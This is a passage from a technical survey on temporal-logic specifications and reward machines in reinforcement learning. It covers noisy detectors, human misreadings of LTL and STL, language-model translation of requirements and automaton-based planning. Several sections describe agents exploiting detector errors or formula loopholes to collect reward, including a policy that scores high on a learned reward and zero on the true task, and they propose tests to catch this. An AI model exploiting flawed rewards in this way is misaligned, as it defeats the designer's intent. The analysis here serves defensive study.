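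Li and colleagues' simplest test is a mining task on a grid. A robot must dig up gold, which lies in the four rightmost squares, and bring it to a depot. Arriving with gold earns 1 point, arriving without it ends the episode, and each move loses 0.05 points, so digging everywhere substantially lowers the score. The robot cannot tell gold from worthless ore and has only a fixed belief about each square. They varied how far these beliefs were from the truth, once with fairly even errors across the grid and once with a single square that wrongly seemed to contain gold. With correct beliefs, all methods performed almost optimally. Thresholding still worked with small errors, but failed as soon as the belief about one square crossed the threshold and gave that square the wrong label.

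Independent belief updating did poorly overall because the agent usually dug in the same square repeatedly and counted each dig as a new chance of finding gold. If the agent gives a square a 60 percent chance of gold, three digs there raise the agent's belief that it has gold to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, although repeated digging in one square reveals nothing new. A variant that accounted for this was much more robust, but it is hard to apply outside small grids.

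The other two tests used images and hid part of the environment. In the traffic-light task, a car has to cross an intersection, collect a package and return without running a red light. The car sees only forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection. If green is more common than red, thresholding then records no violation, which gives the agent a reason to reverse through and ignore the light. In the kitchen task, a robot has to make sure that three chores are done, each of which has a one-in-three chance of being done from the start. The robot cannot see which are done from outside the kitchen. Independent belief updating treats every step outside as another one-in-three chance, so after t steps outside the kitchen it gives the probability that the dishes are clean as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which is 98 percent after ten steps.

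Thresholding failed completely on the traffic light task but made progress in the kitchen, while independent belief updating did the reverse. In all three domains, an agent can seek out the errors by digging, reversing or loitering. Li and colleagues proposed a different estimator, a recurrent neural network that predicts the state of the reward machine from the whole history and so can learn that dishes stay dirty unless they are washed. On both image tasks, averaged over eight runs, an agent using this network did about as well as one that could see the true machine state.

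The follow-up, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), attributes the trouble to correlated errors when an agent queries a detector repeatedly. It also proves that the choice of detector does not change which behaviour is optimal, although a good detector makes that behaviour easier to learn. The proof assumes that the agent receives the true reward during training and lacks the true labels only when it acts, so somebody must know throughout training whether the gold was real. The theorem therefore does not cover the delivery example above, where the robot is trained on the detector's own output without the true reward to correct it.

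Other studies rely on the same assumption. Parać and colleagues address a harder problem, in which the agent must also learn the reward machine from noisy labels. Each proposition has a sensor with a given sensitivity (the chance of detecting the proposition when it is true) and specificity (the chance of not detecting it when it is false), and the agent uses Bayes' rule to turn each reading into a probability that the proposition is true. A logic-learning program then searches for a small machine that explains most of the traces, with a penalty for each trace left unexplained. Whenever the agent produces a trace that probably does not fit the current machine, the program learns a new one. On gridworld tasks such as fetching coffee and taking it to the office, the agents performed about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines across many noise settings.

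In their follow-up study, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) extend the method to continuous environments. It again matched handwritten reward machines, and it outperformed a recurrent network that had to learn the history unaided. The paper also shows that an accurate detector's positive readings can be unreliable when few cells satisfy the proposition. In a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines, a detector with 99 percent sensitivity and specificity is right only 65 percent of the time when it reports coffee, because the 106 other cells together produce roughly one false alarm for every two true detections. For the office, which occupies a single cell, the figure is 48 percent, so a positive reading is more likely to be wrong than right.

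These probabilities weight every cell equally, but an agent doesn't visit cells evenly. If it heads straight for the coffee machine, it spends far more than 2 in 108 of its steps there, so a positive reading is more likely to be correct. A positive reading is less likely to be correct if the agent has found a way to trigger the sensor elsewhere. Parac and colleagues assume that the noise is random and that the agent always learns for certain, for example from a human supervisor, whether an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal. The agent therefore can't earn a reward by fooling a sensor. Their results show that the method copes with random noise, but not how it would handle errors that an agent can exploit for reward.

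Verginis and colleagues come closer to modelling errors tied to particular places. Their agent does not know in advance which propositions hold in which cells. It keeps a probability for each, updates it with every new sensor reading and uses the more probable value as the label. Meanwhile, it learns the reward machine from the rewards it receives. They prove that the agent eventually learns an equivalent machine and a policy that accomplishes the task, and in their experiments it converged better than a version that never updated its beliefs. The proof assumes that episodes are long enough and that, after some finite time, the estimated labels are more likely to be right than wrong. Early in training, an agent could seek out a mislabelled cell, but further readings are supposed to correct the mistake, and the true reward also corrects it. A cell with a permanent reflection violates the condition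 on the labels, because every further reading there reinforces the error.

### Learned detectors

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent without the true reward. It first trains a neural network on a fixed set of labelled recordings to predict the propositions. The agent can then be given any reward machine over those propositions, and it computes its own rewards from the network's predictions as it learns. As with the delivery robot, the network's errors are fixed, the agent can seek them out, and there is no true reward during training to reveal them.

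They tested the approach in two simulated environments. In the first, an eight-by-eight grid with coloured shapes, they recorded 5,000 random runs of 100 steps. In the second, which has a robot gripper, two drawers and three boxes, they recorded 350 runs by steering the gripper themselves, never handling more than one box per run. They evaluated the trained policies using the true labels. The policies matched the best known result on three of the four grid tasks and succeeded in 94 percent of cases on the fourth. On a task that gives 1 point for every step in which the gripper holds up the red box, they averaged 1,538 points, compared with 736 for the best recorded run. On a task that requires picking up all three boxes in turn, the policies did better than any recorded run, none of which had succeeded. The weakest reported result was an average success rate of 61 percent on a task that may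 require opening a drawer to find the green box.

A comparison method used the same recordings but predicted the rewards for each whole task directly, without separate propositions. With the gripper, its policies collected high rewards according to the learned reward model but scored zero on all three tasks under the true labels. The result supports learning a few simple detectors and combining them with logic. A proposition such as "the left drawer is open" occurs often in the recordings, whereas a full task may hardly occur.

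It is uncertain how far this carries over to real robots. In the gripper environment, the network received object positions from the simulator instead of camera images, which makes most of the propositions easy to predict. A handwritten program labelled the recordings and also provided the ground truth for the final measurement, so an error in it would have affected both the detector and the test. Li and colleagues warn that ambiguity in the propositions remains a concern and that an attacker could craft inputs that flip them. A user of the method has to trust the people or program that labelled the recordings, and also the network's behaviour in situations the recordings don't cover.

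### Propositions as arithmetic

Another approach dispenses with most of the handwritten labelling code. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, object that researchers usually treat the labelling function as a black box, which invites errors and makes the formula above it harder to interpret. They use an extension of LTLf in which conditions on numbers, text or database entries take the place of propositions. In their warehouse example, the robot has to pick up a certain box, and the condition is

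(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10.

A task may require that the robot be within a distance r of the point (x₀, y₀), that the identifier match, and that the weight be under 10. Software replaces each condition with a letter, which leaves an ordinary LTLf formula that can be converted into an automaton. At every step, a solver, a general program for checking logical and arithmetical conditions, determines which letters are true. To keep this computation manageable, the language excludes conditions that compare a variable's value at one step with its value at the next.

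The benefit is that readers can inspect the definition for mistakes, and it may contain one. Olivieri and colleagues set the weight to 0 when the robot carries nothing, so an empty-handed robot meets the weight limit. Unless the identifier appears only after the robot has lifted the box, the robot can satisfy the condition by standing next to it. The solver would evaluate this condition correctly as written, so it would not reveal the mistake. Adding "weight > 0" fixes the problem.

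Constants need the same attention. In a second example, a car must visit two points in a car park without crossing an unsafe area, and one clause requires its x-coordinate to stay between x_min and x_max at all times. This is correct if x_min and x_max are the edges of the safe strip, but if a user enters the edges of the unsafe area instead, the clause requires the car to stay between those edges.

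On a real robot, the values of x, y, weight and i come from sensors. A position estimate that jumps near a metal shelf will cause errors in the solver, just as it would in handwritten code. Two runs with the same values for every variable get the same verdict, so a formula can protect the lamp only if the lamp's position or condition is among the variables. The experiments compared ways of learning from such formulas on a simulated car and a simulated arm, without introducing errors into the variables.

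### Testing a detector on the states the policy visits

In the delivery example, testing 20 randomly chosen cells would miss the false cell four times out of five, while testing on runs of the finished policy would find it immediately. The following procedure is based on that difference.

1. **Write down each definition, with its hard cases.** Is a half-full cup coffee? Is the doorway part of the office? Without answers, nobody can tell a detector error from a wrong definition.
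2. **Set up a reference that the agent's reward never uses.** In a simulator this can be the true state. On a physical robot it can be a second camera at another angle, a scale under the desk, or a person who inspects the scene afterwards. A person who watches the detector's own video feed is not independent of the detector.
3. **Train the policy on the detector as it stands, then record fresh runs.** If possible, train several policies from different random starts, since each may find a different error.
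4. **Check the labels that decided the outcome.** These are the ones that moved the automaton or reward machine to a new state, such as the reading of "delivered" that completed the task. Add a random sample of the other steps, because a missed *vase* leaves no such mark.
5. **Count errors per run and compare the two success rates.** For the delivery robot, the detector would report about 98 successes in 100 runs and the reference none. If the check finds no error in 300 independent runs, the error rate per run is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.
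6. **Repair the detector, train again and test again.** The new policy will go to different places, so the old test no longer covers it.

If the reference is automatic, the tester can also train a separate policy solely to make the detector and the reference disagree. This test is harsher than step 3 because it finds errors that the current policy has not exploited. It can also report errors that no useful policy would encounter, so the designer has to decide which are worth fixing.

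The comparison in step 5 is also useful during training. Li and colleagues plotted the agent's self-computed reward against its reward under the true labels as it learned. For the agents with separate propositions, the true-label reward rose when the self-computed reward did. For the comparison method with the gripper, the self-computed reward rose while the true-label reward stayed near zero. A tester who sees that pattern can stop the training early.

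The repaired detector also needs data from outside the routes the policy usually takes. Parac and colleagues had a related problem when they learned reward machines from an agent's own traces. A policy that exploits the current machine keeps to a few nearly optimal paths, so failures and alternative routes disappear from the data. To compensate, they added artificial traces generated from the machine. The equivalent for a detector is to keep the original test set and add the errors found in each round. Otherwise the repair may fix the error caused by the reflection in the glass door but bring back a mistake that an earlier version had corrected.

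## Writing the formula and checking that it says what was meant

Even if every label is right, the formula can combine them wrongly. A person may write the formula, a language model may translate it from an English requirement, or a program may infer it from observed behaviour. In each case somebody has to check whether the formula means what the designer intended, and experiments suggest that people are poor at this when they have only the formula.

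### Writing formulas by hand

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on the mistakes people make when writing formulas. The project began after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. The audience did not notice, although some of them knew the logic.

The study ran in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions and answered each other's, which gave the researchers a list of suspected misconceptions. They then tested for these in 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants had to translate a formula into English, write a formula for an English sentence, and judge whether a given trace satisfied a formula.

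Writing formulas was the hardest task. In the last three rounds, two with students and one with researchers, the students got 47 percent of their formulas wrong both times, and the researchers got 28 percent wrong. When translating from LTL into English, the students made errors 23 and 24 percent of the time, and the researchers 15 percent.

The commonest mistake was to leave out an "always", which happened in 64 of the 398 formulas. Here are four typical errors:

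| Intended | Written | What the written formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| G(x → G y): once x occurs, y holds from then on | G(x → y) | y only at the steps where x holds |
| x ∧ X y: x now, y at the next step | x ∧ y | both now |
| ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red): red is on at exactly one step | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | red goes off for good at some point, after any amount of flickering |
| red U ¬red: red stays on until it goes off | (G red) U ¬red | red is off at the first step |

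Four of the researchers' answers contained the error in the third row or one like it. The researchers who wrote them apparently read F as "at the first step where red is on", but it means "at some step". Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. They describe the written formula in the last row as unsatisfiable, but it holds whenever the light is off at the start, because "until" is then satisfied immediately and G red never has to hold.

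"Until" also misled people reading formulas. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought x U y holds even if y never becomes true. Others thought x has to become false when y becomes true. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) open *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk on putting these misconceptions to use, by comparing the correct reading of x U y with the second misreading.

The participants worked on abstract questions without a tool for testing their formulas, and all the students took the same course at one university. A designer with a simulator might catch more errors, but a tool uses the formula as written, so it will train a robot on G(x → y) even when the designer meant G(x → G y). In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed three groups familiar with LTL about LTLf, its finite-trace version, and again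 found mistakes, even among experts.

### Reading somebody else's formula

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people find mistakes in STL specifications written by someone else. The 62 participants were shown a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents that never move. Each participant judged 30 combinations of a map and a specification, saying whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

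Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while picking one of the three answers at random would give 33 percent. Unfamiliar symbols do not seem to be the main reason for the low accuracy, because participants did no better when they saw the specification as indented English text or as a decision tree. The length and nesting of the formula made no significant difference either, although all the specifications were fairly short.

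Participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and approve the specification when they find it. Such errors are especially serious when specification gaming is a concern, because a loophole is a bad run that satisfies the formula, and a reader who stops at the first good run will miss it.

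People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Researchers in the field may be overconfident too. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

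Most participants had little or no training and had only just learned the rules of the game, so 45 percent is not an estimate of how a professional would do on a familiar system. The bias towards approval is harder to dismiss, because Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace questions from the LTL study and found that people there also had more trouble recognising a violation than a match.

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether a better procedure would help. They gave 55 people ten specifications each for a similar game and asked whether the blue agent would always win. One group just answered. A second group first had to draw example runs that satisfied the specification, either three winning runs before calling it valid or one losing run before calling it invalid. A third group did the same, and software told them whether each run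 satisfied the specification.

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. This task had only two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50 percent, and the result does not show an improvement on the earlier 45 percent. The scoring also worked against the third group, whose members could give up and guess after three failed attempts at a run, because the researchers counted every such guess as wrong. Even so, the result is discouraging, because a careful reader ought to draw a counterexample. Participants still had to understand the formula well enough to think of one.

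### Translation by language models

Language models can take over the step where human authors make most mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA 15 requirements from seven real requirements documents. Each model saw two worked examples and translated every requirement five times in separate sessions, choosing the propositions itself. Newcomb and Ochoa checked by hand whether each of the 450 formulas captured the requirement, and accepted any logically equivalent version.

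The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63 percent for GPT 5-mini to 83 percent for GPT 5.2. With five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87 or 93 percent of the requirements, but someone then has to identify it. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The kinds of error are more likely to last than the percentages. A formula could have several:

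| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A proposition is badly formulated | 29 |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| An expected temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| Propositions are defined but never used | 12 |
| A proposition is worded in the negative | 8 |
| The formula adds an implication that the requirement lacks | 7 |
| An operator is misused | 6 |
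| The syntax is wrong | 2 |

A program can catch wrong syntax and unused propositions without knowing what the requirement means, but most other errors show up only when somebody compares the formula with the requirement. One kind of proposition error is the compound proposition, where a model combines several conditions under one name. This hides part of the logic from anyone who reads only the formula, and it makes the proposition harder to detect.

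One requirement accounted for many failures. It says that a system permits manual override except under two conditions, which we can call c₁ and c₂. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula of the form

G((mode ∧ ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) → X override).

This requires override to be available in the normal case. But if c₁ or c₂ holds, the left side of the implication is false, so the implication is true whether or not the system permits override. The formula therefore omits the prohibition, which was the point of the sentence, and needs a separate clause for it, such as G((c₁ ∨ c₂) → ¬override). Only 17 percent of the attempts at this requirement were correct. Under another difficult requirement, only the person who started a call may talk, and everybody else may only listen. The models often formalised only one half of this, and 27 percent of attempts were correct.

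Agreement between attempts is a poor substitute for checking the formula. GPT 5.2 had the most correct first attempts but repeated the same formula least often, partly because it wrote it in several equivalent ways. On the override requirement, different models made the same mistake, so a majority vote could well have accepted it.

Earlier results were much worse. Newcomb and Ochoa cite NL2CTL, a 2024 system for a related logic, which reached 46.4 percent accuracy after special training, while a language model given only examples and instructions reached 2 percent. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) likewise warns that engineers have to supervise such translations closely. The interactive tool nl2spec (2023), which Newcomb and Ochoa also describe, can make this easier by showing which fragment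 of the sentence became which part of the formula, so the user can correct a single fragment. This should help especially with omissions, because the user can see when a phrase has no counterpart in the formula.

### Inferring a formula from behaviour

When nobody can state the rule, a program can try to infer it from the behavior of people or machines that follow it. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) call this norm inference in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. The program receives an MDP without a reward, a set of propositions and some recorded runs, and searches for an LTL formula that the people or machines in those runs seem to be trying to satisfy.

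To compare candidates, they define a violation cost. This is the smallest number of steps that one would have to delete from a run for the remainder to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. If the rule is to stay out of a room and the robot spends two steps there, the cost is a little under 2. The program then evaluates a candidate φ in four steps:

1. It turns φ into an automaton and pairs the automaton's states with those of the environment, so that the combined state records the relevant history.
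2. It estimates the demonstrator's policy in this combined model from the recorded runs.
3. It computes the expected violation cost of that policy and subtracts the cost of a policy that acts at random.
4. It weighs the result, which should be as far below zero as possible, against the length of φ.

The subtraction in the third step rules out trivial formulas. Neither the demonstrations nor a random policy can violate "always true", so that formula scores zero. A good candidate holds in the demonstrations and is hard to satisfy by accident. The search uses genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines formulas and keeps the better ones. It returns every candidate that no other candidate beats on one criterion without doing worse on the other.

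Kasenberg and colleagues compared this approach with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In their example, a robot should care for a patient if and only if the patient's last signal was consent. With shorter names for the propositions, the norm is

G( (given → ((X care) U withdrawn)) ∧ (withdrawn → ((¬X care) U given)) ).

At each step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1. A planner given the norm produced 30 runs of 30 steps as training data for inverse reinforcement learning. In each of 500 trials, the resulting policy took the wrong action on 30 to 70 percent of steps. Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to a lack of memory, because the state does not record the patient's last signal and a reward that depends only on the current transition cannot take that signal into account.

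The experiment does not quite show that. The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so a robot with no other memory can obey the norm by following a signal when there is one and otherwise repeating its last action. A reward of 1 for each action that fits this rule would teach the robot to follow it. In the experiment, however, each of the six states had its own feature, so the learned reward depended on the state alone. The next state depends only on the action and on chance, so under any such reward the same action is best in all six states. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time. The general argument still holds for other tasks. For example, if the office robot's state contained only its position, no reward on single transitions could teach it when to head for the coffee machine and when to head for the office.

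They also did not show norm inference succeeding on the consent task. They say it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time because the formula is so complex. They instead tested the reverse case, in which a demonstrator on a four-by-four grid followed random rewards and no norm. In many of the 50 trials, an agent that obeyed the inferred formulas earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

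The consent formula has the problem with "until" described above. (X care) U withdrawn requires the patient to withdraw consent at some point, so if the patient never does, the robot violates the formula however well it behaves. This makes no difference over an endless run of the simulation, where the patient eventually withdraws consent, but it would with a real patient.

Inferred formulas are also limited by the demonstrations. Suppose every recorded run of the office robot happens to avoid the kitchen. The formula G ¬kitchen then scores well, because it holds in every run and a random policy would often violate it, even though nobody intended it as a rule. Kasenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the method relies on propositions somebody has already chosen. If no proposition refers to the vase, the method cannot infer a rule about it, however many careful demonstrations it is given.

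### Automated refinement

A program can also rewrite a formula that an agent has failed to learn to satisfy. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which does this for specifications written in SpectRL. SpectRL is a small language in which the designer combines commands such as "achieve *b*" and "ensuring *c*" in sequence or as alternatives. Each specification corresponds to a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space and whose edges are tasks of the form "get from this region to that one without leaving the safe area".

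AutoSpec first lets a learning algorithm train a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds less often than a threshold set by the user, it examines sample runs and tries four changes in order:

- It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and removes from the safe area the places where runs came to grief.
- It adds a waypoint between the two regions.
- It cuts out of the starting region those states from which the agent failed.
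- It builds an alternative route to the target through other nodes.

The method keeps the first change that raises the success rate above the threshold and retrains the agent on the new graph. In one example with nine rooms, the intermediate region contained a trap the agent could not escape. Reaching the trap counted as progress under the original specification, so the refined one excludes it. Ambadkar and colleagues report that agents could learn from refined specifications where existing methods had failed with the originals.

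Every run that satisfies the refined specification provably satisfies the original too. But some runs that satisfy the original, and that the designer would have accepted, now count as failures. For example, if the office has two doors and early runs entered through only one, the refined target may exclude the area behind the other.

The guarantee covers only the specification as written, which may differ from what the designer meant. If the original accepts runs in which the robot drops the cup on the way, a refinement may exclude some of them by chance, but the procedure isn't designed to find them. AutoSpec changes the parts of the specification that the agent finds hard to learn, and a loophole is usually easy to learn. It also redraws the regions that define the propositions, so a designer who approved the original definitions should check the new ones before relying on them.

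### A checking routine

The experiments with human readers suggest a division of labour. Software can work out what a formula accepts, and a person can judge whether a particular run is acceptable without reading the formula at all. Siu and colleagues recommend two things in this spirit: showing people example runs alongside the specification, and letting them choose between several specifications instead of approving one. The routine below does both for the office formula,

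φ = F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬vase.

**Example traces.** Before writing the formula, the designer collects some runs that should pass and some that should fail, preferably ones that differ in only one respect. Traces A (the clean delivery), B (the visit to the office before the coffee) and C (the delivery with a broken vase) from the first section are a start. A program then evaluates φ on each run and reports any verdict that differs from the designer's. The failing runs matter most because people readily approve a specification after seeing it work once.

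**Satisfiability.** A program then checks whether any trace satisfies φ, usually by building an automaton and searching for a path to acceptance. It should also check ¬φ, because a formula whose negation is unsatisfiable demands nothing. φ passes both tests, since trace A satisfies it and trace C does not. The test becomes more useful as requirements accumulate. Suppose a manager adds that the robot must go back for more coffee after every visit to the office, and must visit the office again after every coffee:

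G(office → X F coffee) ∧ G(coffee → X F office).

This is compatible with φ on infinite traces, where the robot shuttles back and forth forever. On finite traces the two cannot both be satisfied, because the last coffee would need a later office visit and that visit would need a later coffee. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau* is about checking satisfiability for STL, where engineers need to know whether a whole set of requirements is consistent.

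The program should repeat the test with known facts about the building added. A rule against entering the corridor is logically compatible with φ by itself, but the two conflict if the corridor is the only way to the office.

**Near-miss formulas.** Checking that φ is satisfiable catches few mistakes, because most wrong formulas are satisfiable too. The designer also compares φ with similar formulas that someone might write by mistake. For each one, a program finds a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other, and the designer decides whether that trace is acceptable. In the table, semicolons separate the steps, and the last step repeats if the trace has to be infinite.

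| Change to φ | Trace on which they differ | φ | Rival | Designer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬vase instead of G ¬vase | {coffee}; {vase}; {office, vase} | rejects | accepts | reject |
| (¬vase U office) instead of G ¬vase | {coffee}; {office}; {vase} | rejects | accepts | reject |
| G(coffee → F office) instead of F(coffee ∧ F office) | { }; { } | rejects | accepts | reject |
| (¬office U coffee) ∧ F office instead of F(coffee ∧ F office) | {office}; {coffee}; {office} | accepts | rejects | accept |
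| F(coffee ∧ X F office) instead of F(coffee ∧ F office) | {coffee, office}; { } | accepts | rejects | cannot happen |

The first rival formula omits the "always", a mistake that was common among students. The third is a conditional requirement, which an idle robot satisfies. The fourth forbids the robot to be in the office before it has the coffee, so it wrongly rejects the trace in which the robot starts in the office and goes to fetch a cup. The last trace could occur only if the coffee machine were in the office. The machine is elsewhere, so the two formulas agree on every run that can occur, and the designer need not choose between them.

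φ survives all five comparisons, but somebody had to think of the rivals. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate that part for LTLf. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the traces labelled so far. It picks a current favourite and a rival, and asks the user about a trace on which they differ. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two, along with every other formula that disagrees with the answer. The user can also give hints in plain language, for instance that a delivery should follow each pickup.

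They tested the program on 36 target formulas. When it compared all rival formulas, it identified every target. After ten initial traces, it then needed fewer than seven further questions on average, even with millions of candidates. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 percent. But the user was simulated and never mislabelled a trace. A single wrong answer from a person would remove the correct formula from the list, and the program would settle on another.

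Comparing formulas does not reveal a missing proposition, and φ still accepts the robot that drops its cup on the way. To exclude it, the designer has to add a proposition, say *cup*, which is true while the robot holds a full cup, and then check the new formula in the same way. A natural first attempt at the delivery clause is

F(coffee ∧ (cup U office)).

The trace {coffee, cup}; {cup}; {office} satisfies it, although the robot has dropped the cup on the threshold. "Until" requires *cup* only up to the step before the robot is in the office. A corrected version is

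F(coffee ∧ (cup U (cup ∧ office))).

A shorter alternative is F(cup ∧ office), which requires only that the robot eventually be in the office with a full cup. The two formulas differ on the trace {cup, office}, in which the robot picks up a colleague's coffee without going to the machine.

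## Computing a policy when a model of the environment is known

If the designer knows the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a program can compute a policy before the robot moves. It translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the model of the environment, and finds the policy most likely to succeed in the combined model. The result is exact for that model and formula, so if a loophole in the formula gives the highest probability of success in the model, the policy will use it.

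### From formula to automaton

An automaton is a finite machine that reads a trace step by step and keeps track of progress on the formula. One way to build it is to ask, after each step, what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For the office formula

φ = F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬vase

there are only four possible answers, and each becomes a state.

| Automaton state | What the rest of the run must satisfy | Next state |
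|---|---|---|
| q₀, no coffee | φ | q₃ on vase; otherwise q₁ on coffee alone, q₂ on coffee and office together, q₀ on neither or on office alone |
| q₁, coffee fetched | F office ∧ G ¬vase | q₃ on vase; otherwise q₂ on office, else q₁ |
| q₂, delivered | G ¬vase | q₃ on vase, else q₂ |
| q₃, vase broken | nothing would be enough | q₃ |

In the second row, the robot picks up coffee outside the office. To fulfil the delivery clause, it must now either reach the office, or fetch another coffee and then reach the office. Any run that does the latter also reaches the office, so the clause simplifies to F office. The ban on breaking the vase still applies.

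Over finite traces, the automaton accepts a run that ends in q₂, as the clean delivery (trace A) does. The visit to the office before the coffee (trace B) ends in q₁, and the delivery with a broken vase (trace C) ends in q₃. Unlike the reward machine for this task, the automaton keeps reading after the delivery.

### The product MDP

The robot's position alone doesn't show whether it has fetched the coffee. The product MDP adds that information by pairing each environment state s with an automaton state q. When the robot takes action a in (s, q), the environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the automaton moves to δ(q, L(s′)), where δ is its transition function. The goal no longer depends on the history, only on whether the run ends in a pair containing q₂.

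For a run of H steps, the program works backwards from the end. It sets V_H(s, q) = 1 if q is q₂ and 0 otherwise, and then computes for each earlier step t

V_t(s, q) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′, δ(q, L(s′))),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The value at the start is the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can reach, and the maximising actions form a policy that reaches it. This policy needs no memory beyond the automaton state and the number of steps left.

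Suppose the robot is at the machine with its cup and can take one of two routes. The short route takes two steps and breaks the vase with probability 0.1. The long route takes five steps and never breaks it. Once in the office, the robot can wait there safely. With at least five steps left, the values are

- short route: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9;
- long route: 1 × 1 = 1.

The program chooses the long route. But when only three steps are left, the long route has value 0 and the short one still has value 0.9, so the program sends the robot past the vase. H acts as a deadline, although φ contains none. A designer who picks H to save computing time may add a requirement without noticing.

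The figures 0.9 and 1 also depend on the model. If the vase actually breaks in one of every five runs along the long route, perhaps because children play there, the robot will still take that route, and the computed satisfaction probability will still be 1.

### Endless tasks

An infinite trace has no last step, so the automaton needs a different rule for acceptance. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that passes through its accepting states infinitely often. Take a robot that has to keep delivering coffee forever:

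G F coffee ∧ G F office ∧ G ¬vase.

Its automaton enters an accepting state each time the robot completes a round from the machine to the office, and if the vase breaks, it moves to a rejecting state that it never leaves.

The program looks for accepting end components, because a run never ends and so has no final state to work backwards from. An end component is a set of product states in which the robot can stay forever and can get from any state to any other with probability 1. It is accepting if it contains an accepting state, because the robot can then keep returning to that state forever. The program then maximises the probability of reaching such a component, which takes time polynomial in the size of the product.

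Suppose each round by the short route breaks the vase with probability 0.1. The robot completes ten rounds without breaking it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and 44 rounds with probability below 0.01. Over an endless run the probability is 0, so no accepting end component includes the short route. An accepting end component does include the long route, and a robot that always takes the long route satisfies the formula with probability 1. If the building had only the short route, every policy would satisfy the formula with probability 0.

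Deterministic Büchi automata cannot represent some formulas, such as F G office ("from some point on, stay in the office"), because the run so far doesn't determine whether the robot's current stay is the final one. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can represent this formula by guessing at some point that the robot will stay from then on, and behaving deterministically afterwards. In the product, the guess becomes an extra action for the policy to choose, and a wrong guess leads to rejection. Shao uses limit-deterministic automata and observes that most methods for learning LTL objectives also begin by building an automaton and a product MDP.

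### How large the automaton can grow

The product has at most as many states as the number in the environment times the number in the automaton, so a building with 10,000 states and the four-state office automaton give at most 40,000. Other formulas need much larger automata. If a robot has to visit n rooms in a fixed order, n + 1 automaton states are enough to track its progress. If it may visit them in any order, the automaton has to track which rooms have been visited, which takes 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten rooms and over a million for twenty. A designer could reduce the number of states by imposing an unnecessary order, but the formula would then reject acceptable runs.

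In the worst case, the size of the deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the number of subformulas. A nondeterministic automaton may need one state for each set of subformulas, or about 2ⁿ states for n subformulas. Making it deterministic can require one state for each set of those states, or about 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

### The environment as an opponent

An MDP requires a probability for every possible outcome, but a designer may not know, for example, how often people open a particular door. Reactive synthesis does not use probabilities. It treats the task as a game in which the system and its environment take turns, and searches for a strategy (the field's usual term for a policy) that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does.

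That is often too much to ask. No strategy can get a robot into a room whose door never opens. The designer therefore adds environment assumptions, conditions under which the system promises to meet its goals, and the specification takes the form

assumptions → guarantees.

For LTL in general, synthesis can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Much of the practical work therefore uses a fragment with the name GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Its main part has the form

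(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ),

so if each of the m assumptions comes true again and again, each of the n goals must too. Both sides may also contain safety conditions. GR(1) synthesis takes time quadratic in the number of game states, though that number can itself grow exponentially with the number of propositions.

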